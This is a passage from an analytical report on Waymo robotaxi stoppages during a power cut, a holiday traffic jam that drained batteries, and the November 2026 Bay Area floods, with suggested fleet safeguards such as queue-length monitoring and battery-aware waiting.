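The length of the queue would give an earlier warning. At 40 answers a minute, if more than 40 requests are open, the newest will probably miss its deadline. A fleet-wide monitor could then keep other cars away from the affected junctions, or have them park while there is still room. Waymo has not said whether its cars or dispatchers used a limit on queue length.

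The cars may also have been unsure about the state of the signal. Waymo does not explain what they were unsure about, but a car that detects no light may be facing a power cut, a broken lamp or a fault in its own vision system. Waymo's software update addresses this doubt by giving cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2026 that Waymo was introducing the update across its fleet.

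Better information should reduce the number of requests in the next power cut, but Waymo has not published figures for the reduction. The information would not help if something else made many cars unsure at the same time.

### Empty batteries and flooded streets

Traffic caused the next large stoppage. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in July ran out of power and blocked traffic for hours. A stopped car is in a stable condition only while it has enough energy to move again. A guard that lets a car wait therefore also has to monitor its battery and send it to a charger before its remaining range is too short to reach one.

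On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in the Bay Area. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several Waymo cars could not get through and caused traffic jams. According to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, from the incident registry The Machine Record, the company said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance. Waymo paused service at around 11 a.m. A smaller fleet limits how many cars can get stuck together, but each remaining car still needs a way out of the flooded area.

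Waymo acted earlier before the next storms. It paused all service in San Francisco indefinitely from 4 a.m. on 23 November, according to *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026). Pausing before the rain lets cars return to their depots while the streets are still passable, so they do not compete for remote help or parking spaces during the storm. But nobody can book a ride during the pause, even on streets that stay dry.
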